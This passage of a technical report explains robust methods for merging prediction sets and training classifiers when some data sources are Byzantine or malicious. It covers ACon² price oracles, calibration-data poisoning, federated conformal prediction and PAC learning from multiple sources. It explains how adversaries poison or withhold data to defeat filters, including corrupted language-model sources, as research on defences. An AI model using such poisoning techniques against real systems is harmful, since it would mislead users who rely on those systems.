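On Ethereum, each market updates its set at the end of every trade, and anyone who requests the consensus set gets a combination of the latest ones. In Park and colleagues' test, a trade used about 113,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, without the update and about 726,000 with it, mainly because MVP has to search its bins. Park and colleagues reduced the number of bins to 20 for the Ethereum version to save memory. They also drew the random choices from the current block's difficulty and timestamp, and acknowledged that a dedicated source of randomness would be better.

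### When the consensus set has a gap

The consensus set need not be a single interval. Park and colleagues give an example with K = 3 and β = 1, where the sources' sets are [0, 2], [1, 4] and [3, 5]. A label must be in at least two of these sets to be included, so the consensus set is [1, 2] ∪ [3, 4].

| Labels | Sets that contain them | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 up to 1 | [0, 2] | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | [0, 2] and [1, 4] | 2 |
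| Between 2 and 3 | [1, 4] | 1 |
| 3 to 4 | [1, 4] and [3, 5] | 2 |
| Above 4, up to 5 | [3, 5] | 1 |

The consensus set is therefore [1, 2] together with [3, 4] by the definition, but Park and colleagues' program returns [1, 4]. It checks only the endpoints of the sources' intervals, finds that 1, 2, 3 and 4 each have two votes, and returns everything from the lowest to the highest. The label 2.5 has only one vote, which disproves their argument that if two endpoints have enough votes, so does every label between them.

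The shortcut keeps every label that belongs in the consensus set, so it cannot make the set miss the true label more often. But it can add many labels that no source supports. This is why the two-exchange version returned such a wide interval during the INV attack, although neither exchange's set contained any price between 0.65 and 8.91.

The shortcut also weakens the protection against manipulation. If the source that reported [1, 4] is manipulated, each label in the exact consensus set still has a vote from an honest source, but 2.5 has a vote only from the manipulated one. This can happen only when an honest set has missed the right label. If all the honest sets contain the right label, any honest interval that also contains another accepted label covers everything between the two.

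A lending service that uses only the lowest price in the set gets the same answer from both versions, but a user who takes the midpoint gets different answers, because the midpoint of [1, 4] is 2.5. Sorting all the endpoints and counting votes between each neighbouring pair is an easy way to avoid the problem.

### What an empty set means

An empty consensus set means that at least one honest set missed the consensus label or that the adversary controls more than β sources, because otherwise that label would have had enough votes. The empty set doesn't show which of these happened or which source is at fault.

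Park and colleagues interpret an empty set as "I don't know" and treat it as being as uncertain as a set containing every price. In their data on ether priced in dollars, empty sets appeared at the start, while the learner was still adjusting its scores and thresholds. They made up only 0.01% of the three-market results, compared with 0.3% in the INV data, where markets were slower to correct the attack.

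A user should treat an empty set as a missing price. A lending service should stop issuing loans that depend on the price, and should not use the last known price or accept labels with fewer votes. Either fallback would remove the protection when an attack is most likely.

The service should also wait until all the sources' sets have overlapped for several updates before it resumes. After the INV attack, the misleading interval around 5.07 appeared only ten seconds after an empty set.

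Pausing can be harmful, and an adversary may be able to cause it. If two honest intervals narrowly fail to overlap, a third honest source might supply the votes needed for a consensus, but a manipulated one can withhold them. A service that cannot pause could use the full range covered by the sources' sets, which contains the right price as long as at least one honest set does. When the INV consensus set was empty, this range was 3.98 to 9.51 INV per ether. A cautious service would have valued ether deposits at 3.98 INV and ether debts at 9.51 INV.

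### Earlier rules for merging sets

Engineers used interval voting long before ACon². Keith Marzullo's *Tolerating failures of continuous-valued sensors* (1990) combines sensors that each report an interval. As Park and colleagues describe it, the method requires a working sensor's interval to always contain the true value. If at most β sensors fail, the true value must then lie in at least K − β of the K intervals. Park and colleagues consider this requirement impractical because an interval that can never miss may have to be very wide. ACon² instead allows each honest source to miss at a small, controlled rate.

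In 2019, Giovanni Cherubin proposed combining conformal prediction sets by majority vote, assuming no adversary and a fixed data distribution. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, extended this to any kind of uncertainty set. Their sources may depend on each other in any way, for instance because they all analysed the same public data. They proved that the merged set misses the true value at most twice as often as the individual sets are allowed to.

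They also found that when a label needs more than half the votes, the merged set is never longer than the longest input interval. With a lower threshold, it can be longer. But voting doesn't always produce smaller sets than simpler methods. If three intervals are nested and have lengths 10, 8 and 3, the majority set has length 8, while choosing one at random gives an average length of 7.

If an odd number of intervals all have the same length and share at least one point, their majority set is the interval with the median midpoint. This was the case for the three markets at the start of this section, where each interval was 10 dollars long and the majority set was 1063 to 1073, centred on the median quote of 1068. Voting on sets therefore keeps the median's resistance to extreme reports and also provides a range.

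Gasparin and Ramdas note that the merged set can have gaps or be empty, though both were rare in their simulations. If the user needs a single interval, they suggest filling the gaps, as Park and colleagues' shortcut does. With no adversary, filling the gaps only makes the result less precise.

### Votes against poisoned calibration data

An adversary may be able to tamper with individual data points without controlling a whole source. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) considers an adversary that can add, delete or relabel a limited number of the points used to train and calibrate an image classifier, but cannot alter the image being classified.

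One method divides the calibration data into separate parts that serve as artificial sources. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based on its pixel values, so reordering the data does not change the parts. The learner uses each part to compute a separate threshold and prediction set, then keeps the labels that enough of these sets contain. Adding, deleting or relabelling one point affects only one part, so an adversary who can tamper with four points can change at most four prediction sets.

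This makes it possible to check each prediction separately. In one experiment, Scholten and Günnemann divided 1,000 images into 22 parts and aimed for a miscoverage rate of 10%. Under their formula, a label needs 18 of the 22 votes to enter the prediction set. A label with all 22 votes could lose four and stay in the set, and a label with at most two votes could gain 15 and still be left out. For over 93% of the prediction sets, an adversary with four poisoned points could not remove any label, and for over 87% of them, 15 poisoned points were not enough to add one.

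The sets in this experiment averaged 0.94 labels, so at least 6% were empty. An empty set has a more ordinary meaning here than in ACon², because it can appear on clean data when no label fits an image well enough.

Poisoned training data is harder to resist because it can change both the thresholds and the scores of new images. Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and used their votes as the score. With four poisoned training points, they could guarantee for only about 34% of the sets that the adversary could not remove a label. The sets were also much larger, averaging 3.18 labels, partly because each classifier had less data to learn from.

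### Byzantine sources in federated conformal prediction

In *federated learning*, several organisations, such as hospitals that want to protect patient records, train a model together without sharing their data. To calibrate the model, each hospital can send a summary of its scores to a central server, which chooses one threshold for everyone. Corrupt hospitals can lower the threshold with false low scores, as in the earlier example of language models, or make the sets uselessly large with false high ones.

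*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called Rob-FCP. Each hospital sends a histogram that shows what share of its scores falls in each range. The server measures the distance between each pair of histograms. If it expects B honest hospitals, it gives each hospital a suspicion score equal to the average distance between its histogram and the B − 1 most similar histograms. It keeps the B hospitals with the lowest suspicion scores and calculates the threshold from their histograms.

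Suppose that three of five hospitals are honest and the other two send identical false histograms. The server compares each hospital with two neighbours. A colluder matches its partner perfectly, but its second neighbour has to be an honest hospital, which raises its suspicion score. The method needs an honest majority because in a larger group of colluders, each one's neighbours could all be colluders.

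A corrupt hospital can avoid detection by sending a histogram close to the honest ones, but then it has little effect on the threshold. This protection is weaker when honest hospitals treat very different patients, because their histograms vary more. If the server does not know how many hospitals are corrupt, Kang and colleagues estimate the number by choosing the value that best explains the histograms.

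Rob-FCP protects only the calibration step. It assumes that the adversary did not interfere with training and cannot lie about how much data each hospital has. Once the server has chosen the threshold, the shared model handles new patients without a vote from the hospitals.

*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) introduces a successor, PRISM-FCP, that also covers training. Each participant sends only a random selection of the model's parameters in each round. Sending M of D parameters multiplies the expected energy of the noise from a corrupt participant by M/D. It also slows training, so it helps only when the reduction in noise outweighs the lost progress. A better-trained model makes the honest histograms more alike, which makes false ones easier to detect.

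The training adversary in this analysis is much weaker than a β-Byzantine one. It adds random noise that averages to zero and doesn't depend on which parameters the participants share. Lari and colleagues also tested more deliberate attacks, such as reversing the sign of updates, and the sets still missed the true label at close to the target rate. But they leave for future work any guarantees against an adversary that adapts to the shared parameters.

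Neither method helps if corrupt sources can also lie about new items. Dubey and colleagues address this case. Their *fixed-set* method exploits their assumption that the same models stay corrupt throughout:

1. All K models score the same calibration questions.
2. The learner lists every group of at least K − β models, since any of these could be the honest group.
3. For each group, it averages the members' scores on each calibration question and sets a threshold from these averages.
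4. It keeps an answer to the new question if at least one group's average score for that answer is at or below the same group's threshold.

In the earlier example about which dry material conducts electricity, 14 of the 16 models score every correct calibration answer 0, and on the new question they score copper 0 and wood 0.1. The two corrupt models report 0.8 during calibration and 0.9 for every new answer. A looser method may take its threshold from one group and its average for the new answer from another. A group of 14 that includes both corrupt models has a threshold of 1.6/14, or about 0.114. A group without them gives wood an average of 0.1, so the looser method keeps wood. The fixed-set method rejects wood because every model scores it 0.1 higher than the correct calibration answers, which puts wood's average 0.1 above the threshold of whichever group the learner considers.

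The learner does not try to identify the corrupt models. Dubey and colleagues warn that discarding models that look suspicious can remove answers that the honest models support, even if the sets still meet their target on average. Avoiding this takes more computation. With 16 models and β = 2, there are 137 groups to check, but with 64 models and β = 3, there are 43,745. Overestimating β enlarges the sets only slightly. In simulations, raising it from 2 to 6 added about one-fifth of an answer to the average set, compared with about one full answer for a simpler robust method.

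The methods differ in which parts of the process they let the adversary touch:

| Method | What the adversary may change | What it may not change |
|---|---|---|
| Gasparin and Ramdas | Nothing | Any source's set |
| Scholten and Günnemann | A limited number of training and calibration points | The new item |
| Kang and colleagues | Calibration histograms from a minority of participants | Training, data counts or the new item |
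| Lari and colleagues | Training updates, by adding random noise, and calibration histograms | The new item |
| Dubey and colleagues | Scores from up to β models, for both calibration and new questions | Which models are corrupt, the calibration questions or the honest models' documents |
| Park and colleagues | All data from up to β sources, with a new choice of sources at every step | The consensus label or the other sources |

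ACon² is the only method here that allows the adversary to change which sources it manipulates, which makes it the natural choice for markets. The method of Dubey and colleagues may be better for a fixed panel of models, provided that an attacker cannot corrupt another model after calibration. This condition fails if a malicious document later reaches one of the honest models.

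## Working out what is guaranteed

*ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2023) claims "a desired correctness guarantee under distribution shift and Byzantine adversaries" in the abstract of its published version. How far a lending service can rely on this guarantee depends on how the paper defines correctness and how large the guarantee's error terms are.

### What counts as correct

Park and colleagues call a learner *(α, β, ε)-correct* if its average miscoverage over T steps exceeds α by at most ε in the worst case. In symbols,

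(1/T) Σ_t Pr(y_t ∉ Ĉ_t) ≤ α + ε

for every β-Byzantine adversary and every sequence of label distributions that the assumptions allow. Here y_t is the consensus label at step t and Ĉ_t is the consensus set. The target is α, and ε is the extra error that the learner may make while it adapts. For a good learner, ε shrinks toward zero as T grows.

The definition averages over time and over chance, including the randomness in the labels and in the learner's own choices. A learner with a 1% target can therefore have a miss rate well above 1% in a particular year. *Markov's inequality* limits how likely this is. If a quantity is never negative and averages a, the probability that it reaches c is at most a/c. With an average miss rate of 1%, the probability that the rate in a particular year reaches 10% is at most 10%.

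### The proof for a single step

Theorem 1 of the ACon² paper turns guarantees for the separate sources into one for the consensus set. If the average miss rate of each source's prediction sets is at most α_k + ε_k, then the consensus set is correct with α equal to the sum of the α_k and ε equal to the sum of the ε_k. For a single step with no ε terms, the proof is short:

1. At least K − β sources are honest.
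2. If every honest source's set contains the consensus label, that label gets at least K − β votes. The manipulated sources cannot take votes away, so the label is in the consensus set.
3. The consensus set can therefore miss the label only if at least one honest set misses it.
4. The probability of this is at most the sum of the probabilities that each honest set misses the label.
5. Because of the shared label distribution, an honest source's set misses the consensus label as often as it misses the source's own label, which is at most α_k.
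6. The sum of α_k over the honest sources is at most the sum over all K sources.

(Readers who follow the proof in the 2022 version will find a ∉ in one line where the argument needs ∈.)

The bound is conservative when no source is manipulated. Suppose K = 3, β = 1, and each source's set misses the right label 0.33% of the time, so the theorem's bound is 1%. If an adversary controls one source and withholds its vote, a miss by either honest source removes the right label, which happens at most 0.67% of the time. If all three sources are honest, at least two must miss at once to remove it. When misses are independent, this happens about 0.003% of the time.

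### From one step to a long run

For a long run, Park and colleagues apply the same argument at every step and add up the results. The learner cannot tell which labels are false, so each source's miss rate must be controlled over all the labels it reports. Ordinary conformal prediction can't guarantee this. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) designed MVP, the threshold rule inside ACon², for labels that an adversary may choose after watching everything the learner has done so far.

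A switching adversary is also why the long-run bound must add up the misses of all K sources. Over a year of one-minute steps, three sources that may each miss 0.33% of the time have 1,752 misses each. Suppose these misses never coincide. Whenever one source misses, the adversary can take over one of the other two and withhold its vote, which leaves the right label with a single vote. The consensus set then misses the right label at all 5,256 of these steps, or 1% of the year. If the adversary manipulated the same source all year, only the misses of the two honest sources would count.

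### Dividing the error budget

The practitioner chooses the total α and divides it among the sources. Park and colleagues use equal shares, α_k = α/K. With α = 0.01 and K = 3, each source's set may miss about 0.33% of the time.

Adding sources makes each source's share of the budget smaller and the sets wider. The figures below assume a total budget of 1% and forecast errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 dollars. The last column shows how many past items the ranking method from the previous section needs before it can exclude any label.

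| Sources (K) | Share per source (α_k) | Interval around the forecast | Past items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | ±$10.30 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.33% | ±$11.70 | 299 |
| 5 | 0.20% | ±$12.40 | 499 |
| 7 | 0.14% | ±$12.80 | 699 |

The intervals grow slowly here because errors that follow a bell curve are rarely extreme. Real prices sometimes jump, and the intervals then have to widen more, because an interval that misses only 0.14% of the time may have to cover the largest jump in the data.

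The shares need not be equal. A practitioner who must include one volatile market could give it 0.6% and two steadier ones 0.2% each, which keeps the total at 1% and avoids a very wide interval for the volatile market. The practitioner should fix the shares in advance, because if the learner adjusted them to recent data, an adversary could change them by making a market look volatile.

### Requiring fewer votes

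The learner can also tolerate some honest misses by asking for fewer than K − β votes. The ACon² paper does not include the following calculation, but it needs only Markov's inequality. Suppose a label needs v votes and the adversary withholds all β of its own. Then the right label fails only if at least K − β − v + 1 honest sets miss it. On average, at most (K − β)α_k honest sets miss, so the probability of failure is at most

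(K − β)α_k / (K − β − v + 1).

A lower threshold also helps the adversary, because a false label then needs only v − β votes from honest sources. With K = 7, β = 2 and α_k = 0.01, the options are as follows.

| Votes required | Right label fails, at most | Same, if honest misses are independent | Honest votes a false label needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4.9% | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.001% | 1 |

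These figures are for a single step. Over a long run with a switching adversary, all seven sources count, and the limits in the second column become 7%, 3.5% and 2.3%.

The set of accepted prices can also grow. Suppose each of the five honest intervals is 10 dollars long, for a total length of 50 dollars. If each accepted price lies in at least three of these intervals, the accepted prices cover at most 50/3, or about 17 dollars. With a threshold of four, an accepted price may lie in only two honest intervals, so the limit is 25 dollars. With a threshold of three, it may lie in only one, so the limit is 50 dollars.

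For prices, it is usually better to keep the threshold at K − β and make each source's set more reliable. Lowering α_k from 1% to 0.33% reduces the limit on the failure rate with five votes to 1.7%, the same as with three votes. If errors follow a bell curve, this makes each interval only about 14% longer, and a false price still needs three honest votes. A lower threshold makes more sense when honest sources often miss the true label for unrelated reasons, as when annotators each overlook different details, and rarely vote for false labels.

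### The limit without an adversary

Gasparin and Ramdas also use Markov's inequality to prove that a majority vote contains the right label with probability at least 1 − 2α, where α is the limit on each source's miss rate. The majority vote can fail only if at least half of the K sources' sets miss the right label. On average, at most Kα sets miss, so the probability of failure is at most Kα divided by K/2, which is 2α.

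For an odd number of sources, the limit is slightly lower, at 2αK/(K + 1). For three sources with α = 10%, this gives 15%. That limit is reached if only sources 1 and 2 miss 5% of the time, only sources 1 and 3 miss another 5%, and only sources 2 and 3 miss another 5%. Each source then misses 10% of the time, and the majority fails 15% of the time.

Such an arrangement would be an odd coincidence among honest sources. If all the sources return identical sets, the majority misses as often as each source does. If their misses are independent, the majority misses much less often. Gasparin and Ramdas expect the majority's miss rate to be closer to α than to 2α in many ordinary cases.

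An adversary raises this limit. For seven sources and a majority threshold of four votes, the limit is 1.75α with no manipulation and 2.5α with two manipulated sources. When K = 2β + 1, a majority is K − β votes and the limit is (β + 1)α, which grows with β. Using the 1 − 2α figure when some sources are manipulated will therefore often overstate the protection.

### How large ε is after a year

Theorem 1 is useful only if the ε_k are small. Lemma 2 of the ACon² paper, which comes from Bastani and colleagues' analysis of MVP, is meant to show that they are. When MVP has m bins and the learner has used one of them n times, the expected gap between that bin's miss rate and the target is at most

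√(4cm ln m) · √(n + 1) · ln(n + 2) / n,

where c is a constant of about 3.39. (The full bound has a further term, which is negligible as long as scores don't pile up on a single value. Adding a little random noise to the scores ensures this.)

Park and colleagues used 100 bins in most of their experiments. A year of data with one step per minute has 525,600 steps. In the most favourable case, all the steps fall in one bin, and the formula gives a gap of about 1.44. (The version printed in the 2022 paper gives about 2.07, but the constant stated there fits natural logarithms, which give 1.44.) A miss rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing. If the steps are spread evenly over the 100 bins, the formula gives about 9.3.

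Some of this excess is easy to remove. Bastani and colleagues leave one constant in their analysis free, and choosing it well for this number of steps lowers 1.44 to about 0.7. Using 20 bins, as in the Ethereum version, lowers 1.44 to about 0.5. But a useful ε_k would have to be smaller than each source's target of 0.0033. Even with the best constant, bringing the gap down to 0.01 with 100 bins would take roughly 10,000 years of one-minute steps.

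The lemma also does not apply to the algorithm Park and colleagues tested, whatever the number of steps. The lemma sets MVP's learning rate at about 0.08 for 100 bins, and its proof requires a rate below one half, but they used a rate of 5.

This mismatch probably made little practical difference. When MVP treats all steps as one group, the learning rate affects only the random choice between two neighbouring bins. In the earlier example, where two bins have tallies of −4 and +2 after 100 uses each, MVP picks the bin with the better tally about 67% of the time at either learning rate. The rates lead to clearly different choices only when a bin's tally is far from zero relative to the number of times the learner has used it.

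MVP also performs much better in practice than its bound guarantees. Bastani and colleagues tested it on 30,000 images with a target miss rate of 10% and 40 bins. It missed 9.8% of the time, although the bound allows a gap of about 2.7 even in the most favourable case. They believe the poor dependence on the number of bins comes from their proof, not the algorithm. That is plausible, but good results on images and past prices don't show how MVP would perform against an adversary, who may do something that neither dataset contains.

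### A simpler rule with a useful bound

A practitioner who wants a meaningful guarantee within a year can get one from the simple threshold update in the previous section:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α_k).

Adding up all T updates shows that

average miss rate − α_k = (q_{T+1} − q_1) / (ηT).

The average miss rate can therefore exceed the target by much only if the threshold has risen a lot. Suppose the step size η is 5 dollars, the threshold starts at or above zero, and the source accepts every price once its threshold reaches 500 dollars. The source cannot miss after that point, so the threshold never passes 505 dollars. Over 525,600 steps, the excess is at most 505/(5 × 525,600), or about 0.02%. For three sources, ε is about 0.06%, so the consensus set misses at most about 1.06% of the time on average. Lowering each source's target by 0.02 percentage points brings this bound back to 1%.

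This result holds for any sequence of labels, so Theorem 1 applies to sources that use this rule, under the same assumptions as before. However, the rule may meet its target with poor sets. Bastani and colleagues compared MVP with a similar but simpler rule on scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 over 5,283 steps. The narrowest intervals that never missed would have averaged 0.5 wide. MVP's intervals averaged 0.53, while the simpler rule's averaged 1.84 because it accepted everything on most steps.

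The practitioner therefore has to choose between the simpler rule, whose bound is useful within a year, and MVP, which keeps its thresholds sensible but has no useful bound on how fast it does so. Running both on past data is an easy way to see whether the simpler rule's sets are too wide for these sources.

### Correct sets can still be useless

The correctness definition does not limit the size of the consensus set, so a learner that accepts every price at every step satisfies it.

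When K exceeds 2β, the vote limits how much the adversary can enlarge the set. If a label must receive K − β votes to be accepted, at least K − 2β of them come from honest sources, so the total length of the accepted prices is at most the sum of the honest intervals' lengths divided by K − 2β. With three sources, β = 1 and two honest intervals of 10 dollars each, the limit is 20 dollars. With five sources, β = 2 and three such intervals, it is 30 dollars. Filling the gaps between accepted prices, as Park and colleagues' program does, removes this limit.

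### Average coverage and coverage at one moment

At a 1% miss rate, a learner that runs every minute for a year may miss 5,256 times. The guarantee doesn't restrict when these misses occur, so they could be scattered or form one unbroken stretch of more than three and a half days.

Suppose customers take out loans in only 1% of the minutes in a year. The learner would still meet its target if the consensus set were wrong in every one of those minutes and right in all the others.

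Misses cluster in practice, as they did around the INV attack, and adaptive thresholds can take time to recover. If a price jumps 200 dollars beyond the edge of a source's interval and the forecast doesn't move with it, the simple rule with a step of 5 dollars misses about 40 times in a row before the interval is wide enough.

Standard conformal prediction gives a guarantee for the next item instead of a long-run average. Angelopoulos and colleagues define *marginal coverage* as a probability of at least 1 − α that the set for a new item contains its label. If the data are exchangeable, every minute has at most a 1% chance of a miss, judged before anyone sees the data. This is an average over all the items that might have come next, so the chance of a miss can be much higher for a particular kind of item, such as a minute in the middle of a crash.

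MVP can narrow the gap if the practitioner specifies the important groups of steps in advance, because it can control the miss rate within each group as well as overall. The groups may overlap. Bastani and colleagues tested this on 20 years of daily data for one stock. They numbered the days, grouped them by whether their number was divisible by 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and added different noise to each group. MVP's miss rate stayed close to the target in every group, while the simpler rule met its target overall but missed too often in most groups.

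A lending service could put the minutes with large loan requests in a separate group. If it defines the group the same way for every source, the argument behind Theorem 1 also works within the group, so the service would no longer have to accept a learner that failed on all the large loans. But the group must be identifiable before the learner sees the label, and the guarantee within it is again an average, so an attacker who makes one large request among thousands of honest ones can still choose a bad minute. The proven bounds are also weaker for groups, because each group contains fewer steps.

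The practitioner could instead choose a much smaller α. To allow five expected misses a year, the total must be about 0.001%, which allows each of three sources fewer than two expected misses a year. The ranking method would then need about 315,000 past items per source before it could exclude any price. Even a full year of data would contain too few misses to check whether the sources met this target.

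The one-step proof gives a guarantee for a particular moment if each honest source's chance of a miss at that moment is at most α_k. Marzullo's sensors meet this condition because their intervals never miss. A forecast from past prices meets it only while the market behaves as it did before, which is least likely during a crash or an attack.

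## Training one classifier on the sources' data

The remaining task is to train a classifier that labels new items without further help from the sources. Suppose the learner trains one spam filter on emails from K companies. Each company supplies m emails labelled as spam or genuine, and an adversary controls at most β of the companies.

The standard theory for this task is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The learner chooses from a fixed class of candidate rules, such as all filters that add up a score for each word. A class is PAC learnable if, given enough examples, some learner can get within ε of the best rule's error with probability at least 1 − δ, however small ε and δ are. When the examples are honest and independent, the learner can choose the rule with the fewest training errors. The number of examples it needs grows with the class's *VC dimension*, d, which is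 the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible way.

### The limit for a single pooled dataset

An adversary who controls a fixed share of the examples can make PAC learning impossible. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) studies a learner that draws its examples one at a time. Each example has probability a of coming from an adversary who knows the correct rule and the learning algorithm's current state. No learner can then guarantee an error below a/(1 − a), however many examples it has. This is the limit of ε/(1 + ε) from the start of this report, solved for the error. If a is 10%, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

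The spam filter shows where this number comes from. A learner pools 1,000 emails, 100 of them from an adversary. One honest email in nine contains an invoice, so the 900 honest emails include 100 invoices, all correctly labelled as genuine. The adversary supplies 100 more invoices and labels them all as spam. The learner now has 100 invoices with each label. It would have the same data if invoices were really spam and the adversary had labelled its 100 invoices as genuine. Whichever label the filter gives invoices, it is wrong in one of these two cases, and it then mislabels 11% of future emails. Collecting more data does not help, because the honest and false invoices increase together.

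The lower limit on error is higher if the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz that puts it at 2a, or 20% when a is 10%. For example, if a fifth of all emails contain invoices, the adversary can relabel half of those emails so that the learner sees equal numbers of each label among them. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) nevertheless describes the corrupted share, a, as essentially a lower bound on any learner's error in models like these.

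Learning also takes many examples when the corrupted share is just below the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the gap between the corrupted share and the largest share that the target error ε allows. When the gap is small, halving it can quadruple the number of examples needed.

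### Why it helps to know where each example came from

The attack on the spam filter is easy to see if the learner keeps the datasets separate. Suppose the 1,000 emails come from ten companies that supply 100 each, and the adversary controls one company. Each of the nine honest datasets contains about 11 invoices labelled as genuine. The tenth contains 100 invoices, all labelled as spam. About half the invoices in the pooled data are therefore labelled as spam, even though nine of the ten companies label invoices as genuine.

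In *Robust Learning from Multiple Sources*, a set of slides about his work with Konstantinov, Lampert explains that the adversary's task has become harder, rather than the learner's easier, because the adversary has to fit all its false examples into the datasets it controls.

A learner that merges the datasets before training loses this advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for some data, the error of such a learner exceeds (β/K)/(8(1 − β/K)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. If one source in ten is corrupt, this bound is about 1.4%. The result holds for any amount of data and any training method, including methods designed to resist corrupted examples.

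The advantage also disappears if each source supplies only one example. The learner then has an ordinary pooled dataset in which a fraction β/K of the examples is corrupt, so the limit for pooled data applies.

### Filtering sources by comparing error rates

Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all the honest datasets are independent samples from the same distribution. The adversary sees all the data and knows which algorithm the learner will use. Their learner works in three steps:

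1. For each pair of sources, it finds the candidate rule whose error rates on the two datasets differ most. This largest difference is the pair's *discrepancy*.
2. It trusts a source if its discrepancy is below a threshold for at least half of the other sources.
3. It merges the data from the trusted sources and chooses the rule with the fewest errors on them.

In the invoice example, a filter that treats invoices as genuine makes no errors on invoices from the honest companies and is wrong about every email from the corrupt one, so the discrepancy between the corrupt company and any honest one is 100%. Under a filter that treats invoices as spam, the discrepancy between two honest companies that happen to have 10 and 12 invoices is only 2 percentage points. The learner keeps the data from the nine honest companies and discards the corrupt one's.

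If fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, a corrupt source can pass the filter only if its data are close to those of at least one honest source, because the filter requires it to be close to half of the other sources. Every candidate rule then has a similar error rate on both datasets, so the corrupt data can do little to change which rule looks best. This argument requires that honest datasets become close as they grow, and that training on a dataset close to an honest one is nearly as good as training on the honest one. Lampert notes that many other ways of measuring the distance between datasets fail one of these requirements.

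For yes-or-no labels, the learner can find the discrepancy between two datasets of equal size by training one more classifier. It reverses every label in one dataset, merges the two, and finds the lowest training error any candidate rule achieves on the merged data. The discrepancy is 1 minus twice that error.

This calculation also shows that the filter is useless when the model is flexible enough to memorise any labels, as a large neural network may be. Its lowest training error is then zero, so every pair of sources has a discrepancy of 100% and the learner cannot tell honest sources from corrupt ones. The theory excludes this case by requiring *uniform convergence*, which means that with enough data, every rule's training error is close to its true error at the same time.

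### What the upper bound guarantees

Write s(n) for the largest gap to expect between any candidate rule's training error and its true error, given n honest examples. When fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, Konstantinov and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error exceeds that of the best candidate rule by at most

2s((K − β)m) + 6(β/K)s(m).

The first term is the usual error from learning on all the honest data. The second is the error added by corrupt sources that pass the filter. Any rule's error rate on such a source is within 2s(m) of its error rate on some honest source, which is within s(m) of its true error rate. These sources can therefore shift the learner's estimate of each rule's error rate by up to 3s(m), weighted by their share of the data. The factor doubles to 6 because the learner may underestimate the error of a bad rule and overestimate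 that of the best one.

In one numerical case, ten sources supply 10,000 examples each, and one source is corrupt. With a class of 1,000 candidate rules and δ = 5%, the standard formula for a finite class gives s = 0.79% for the 90,000 honest examples together and 2.6% for a single source. The bound is then 2 × 0.79% + 6 × 0.1 × 2.6%, or about 3.1%. The table gives the bound for other cases, each alongside the bound for a learner with only one source, known to be honest.

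| Sources | Corrupt sources | Examples per source | Bound on extra error | One honest source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 100,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.2% | 14.6% |

In the first three rows, 10% of the data is always corrupt, yet the bound shrinks toward zero as each source supplies more examples, which is impossible with a single pooled dataset.

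Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that an honest company benefits from sharing its data even if some participants are malicious, provided the corrupted fraction is reasonably small. In this example, it has to be very small. With 10,000 examples from each of ten sources, the bound rises to 4.8% if two sources are corrupt and 8.2% if four are, compared with 4.6% for a company that trains only on its own data. The learner may do better than its bound, but this isn't guaranteed.

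The learner does not need to know β, as long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. If no sources are corrupt, the bound matches the usual one for the combined data, apart from small differences in the logarithms. The bound also barely changes if the adversary inspects all the datasets before choosing which to corrupt, rising from 3.1% to 3.3% in the numerical example.

### Why more sources may not help

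The last three rows of the table all describe one million examples, of which 10% are corrupt. The bound is 1.0% when the examples come from ten sources and 6.2% when they come from a thousand. Small datasets differ a lot by chance, so the filter has to allow large differences between them, and it can miss corrupt sources whose data differ by no more than that.

Part of this disadvantage is unavoidable. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for any learner, there are data and an adversary for which the error exceeds (β/K)/(8m) with probability above 1/20, even though a perfect rule exists. This bound depends on the number of sources only through the corrupted fraction, β/K, so if that fraction stays the same, adding sources without adding examples per source cannot reduce the error to zero.

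The size of this unavoidable extra error is less clear. With 10% of sources corrupt and 1,000 examples each, the lower limit is only about 0.001%, thousands of times smaller than the upper bounds. As the number of examples per source, m, grows, the lower limit falls in proportion to 1/m and the upper bound in proportion to 1/√m. The true extra error could lie anywhere between them, depending on the class of rules.

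Adding sources helps if the adversary can corrupt only a fixed number of them. If one of 1,000 sources is corrupt and each provides 1,000 examples, the upper bound falls from 6.2% to about 0.5%. The choice between a few large sources and many small ones therefore depends partly on whether the adversary could corrupt more sources if there were more of them.

### Honest sources with different inputs

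The learner needs the honest sources to have similar inputs as well as the shared label distribution. Suppose one honest company is an accounting firm that receives only invoices and correctly labels them all as genuine. An email filter that marks invoices as spam is wrong about all of the firm's emails but only 11% of another honest company's, so the discrepancy is 89%. The learner discards the firm's data even though every label is right. If all the honest sources differ this much, the learner may discard all of their data.

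Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, allows honest sources to have completely different inputs, as long as one rule labels all of them correctly. He proves that in this setting no learner can guarantee a single classifier that is accurate for every honest source, even with unlimited data and only one corrupt source.

Suppose two of ten companies are accounting firms that receive only invoices, and the other eight never receive any. Firm 1 labels all its invoices as spam, and Firm 2 labels all its invoices as genuine. One of them is lying, but the other eight companies have no data that could show which. Any single filter must choose a label for invoices. If it chooses the liar's, it is wrong about every email the honest firm receives.

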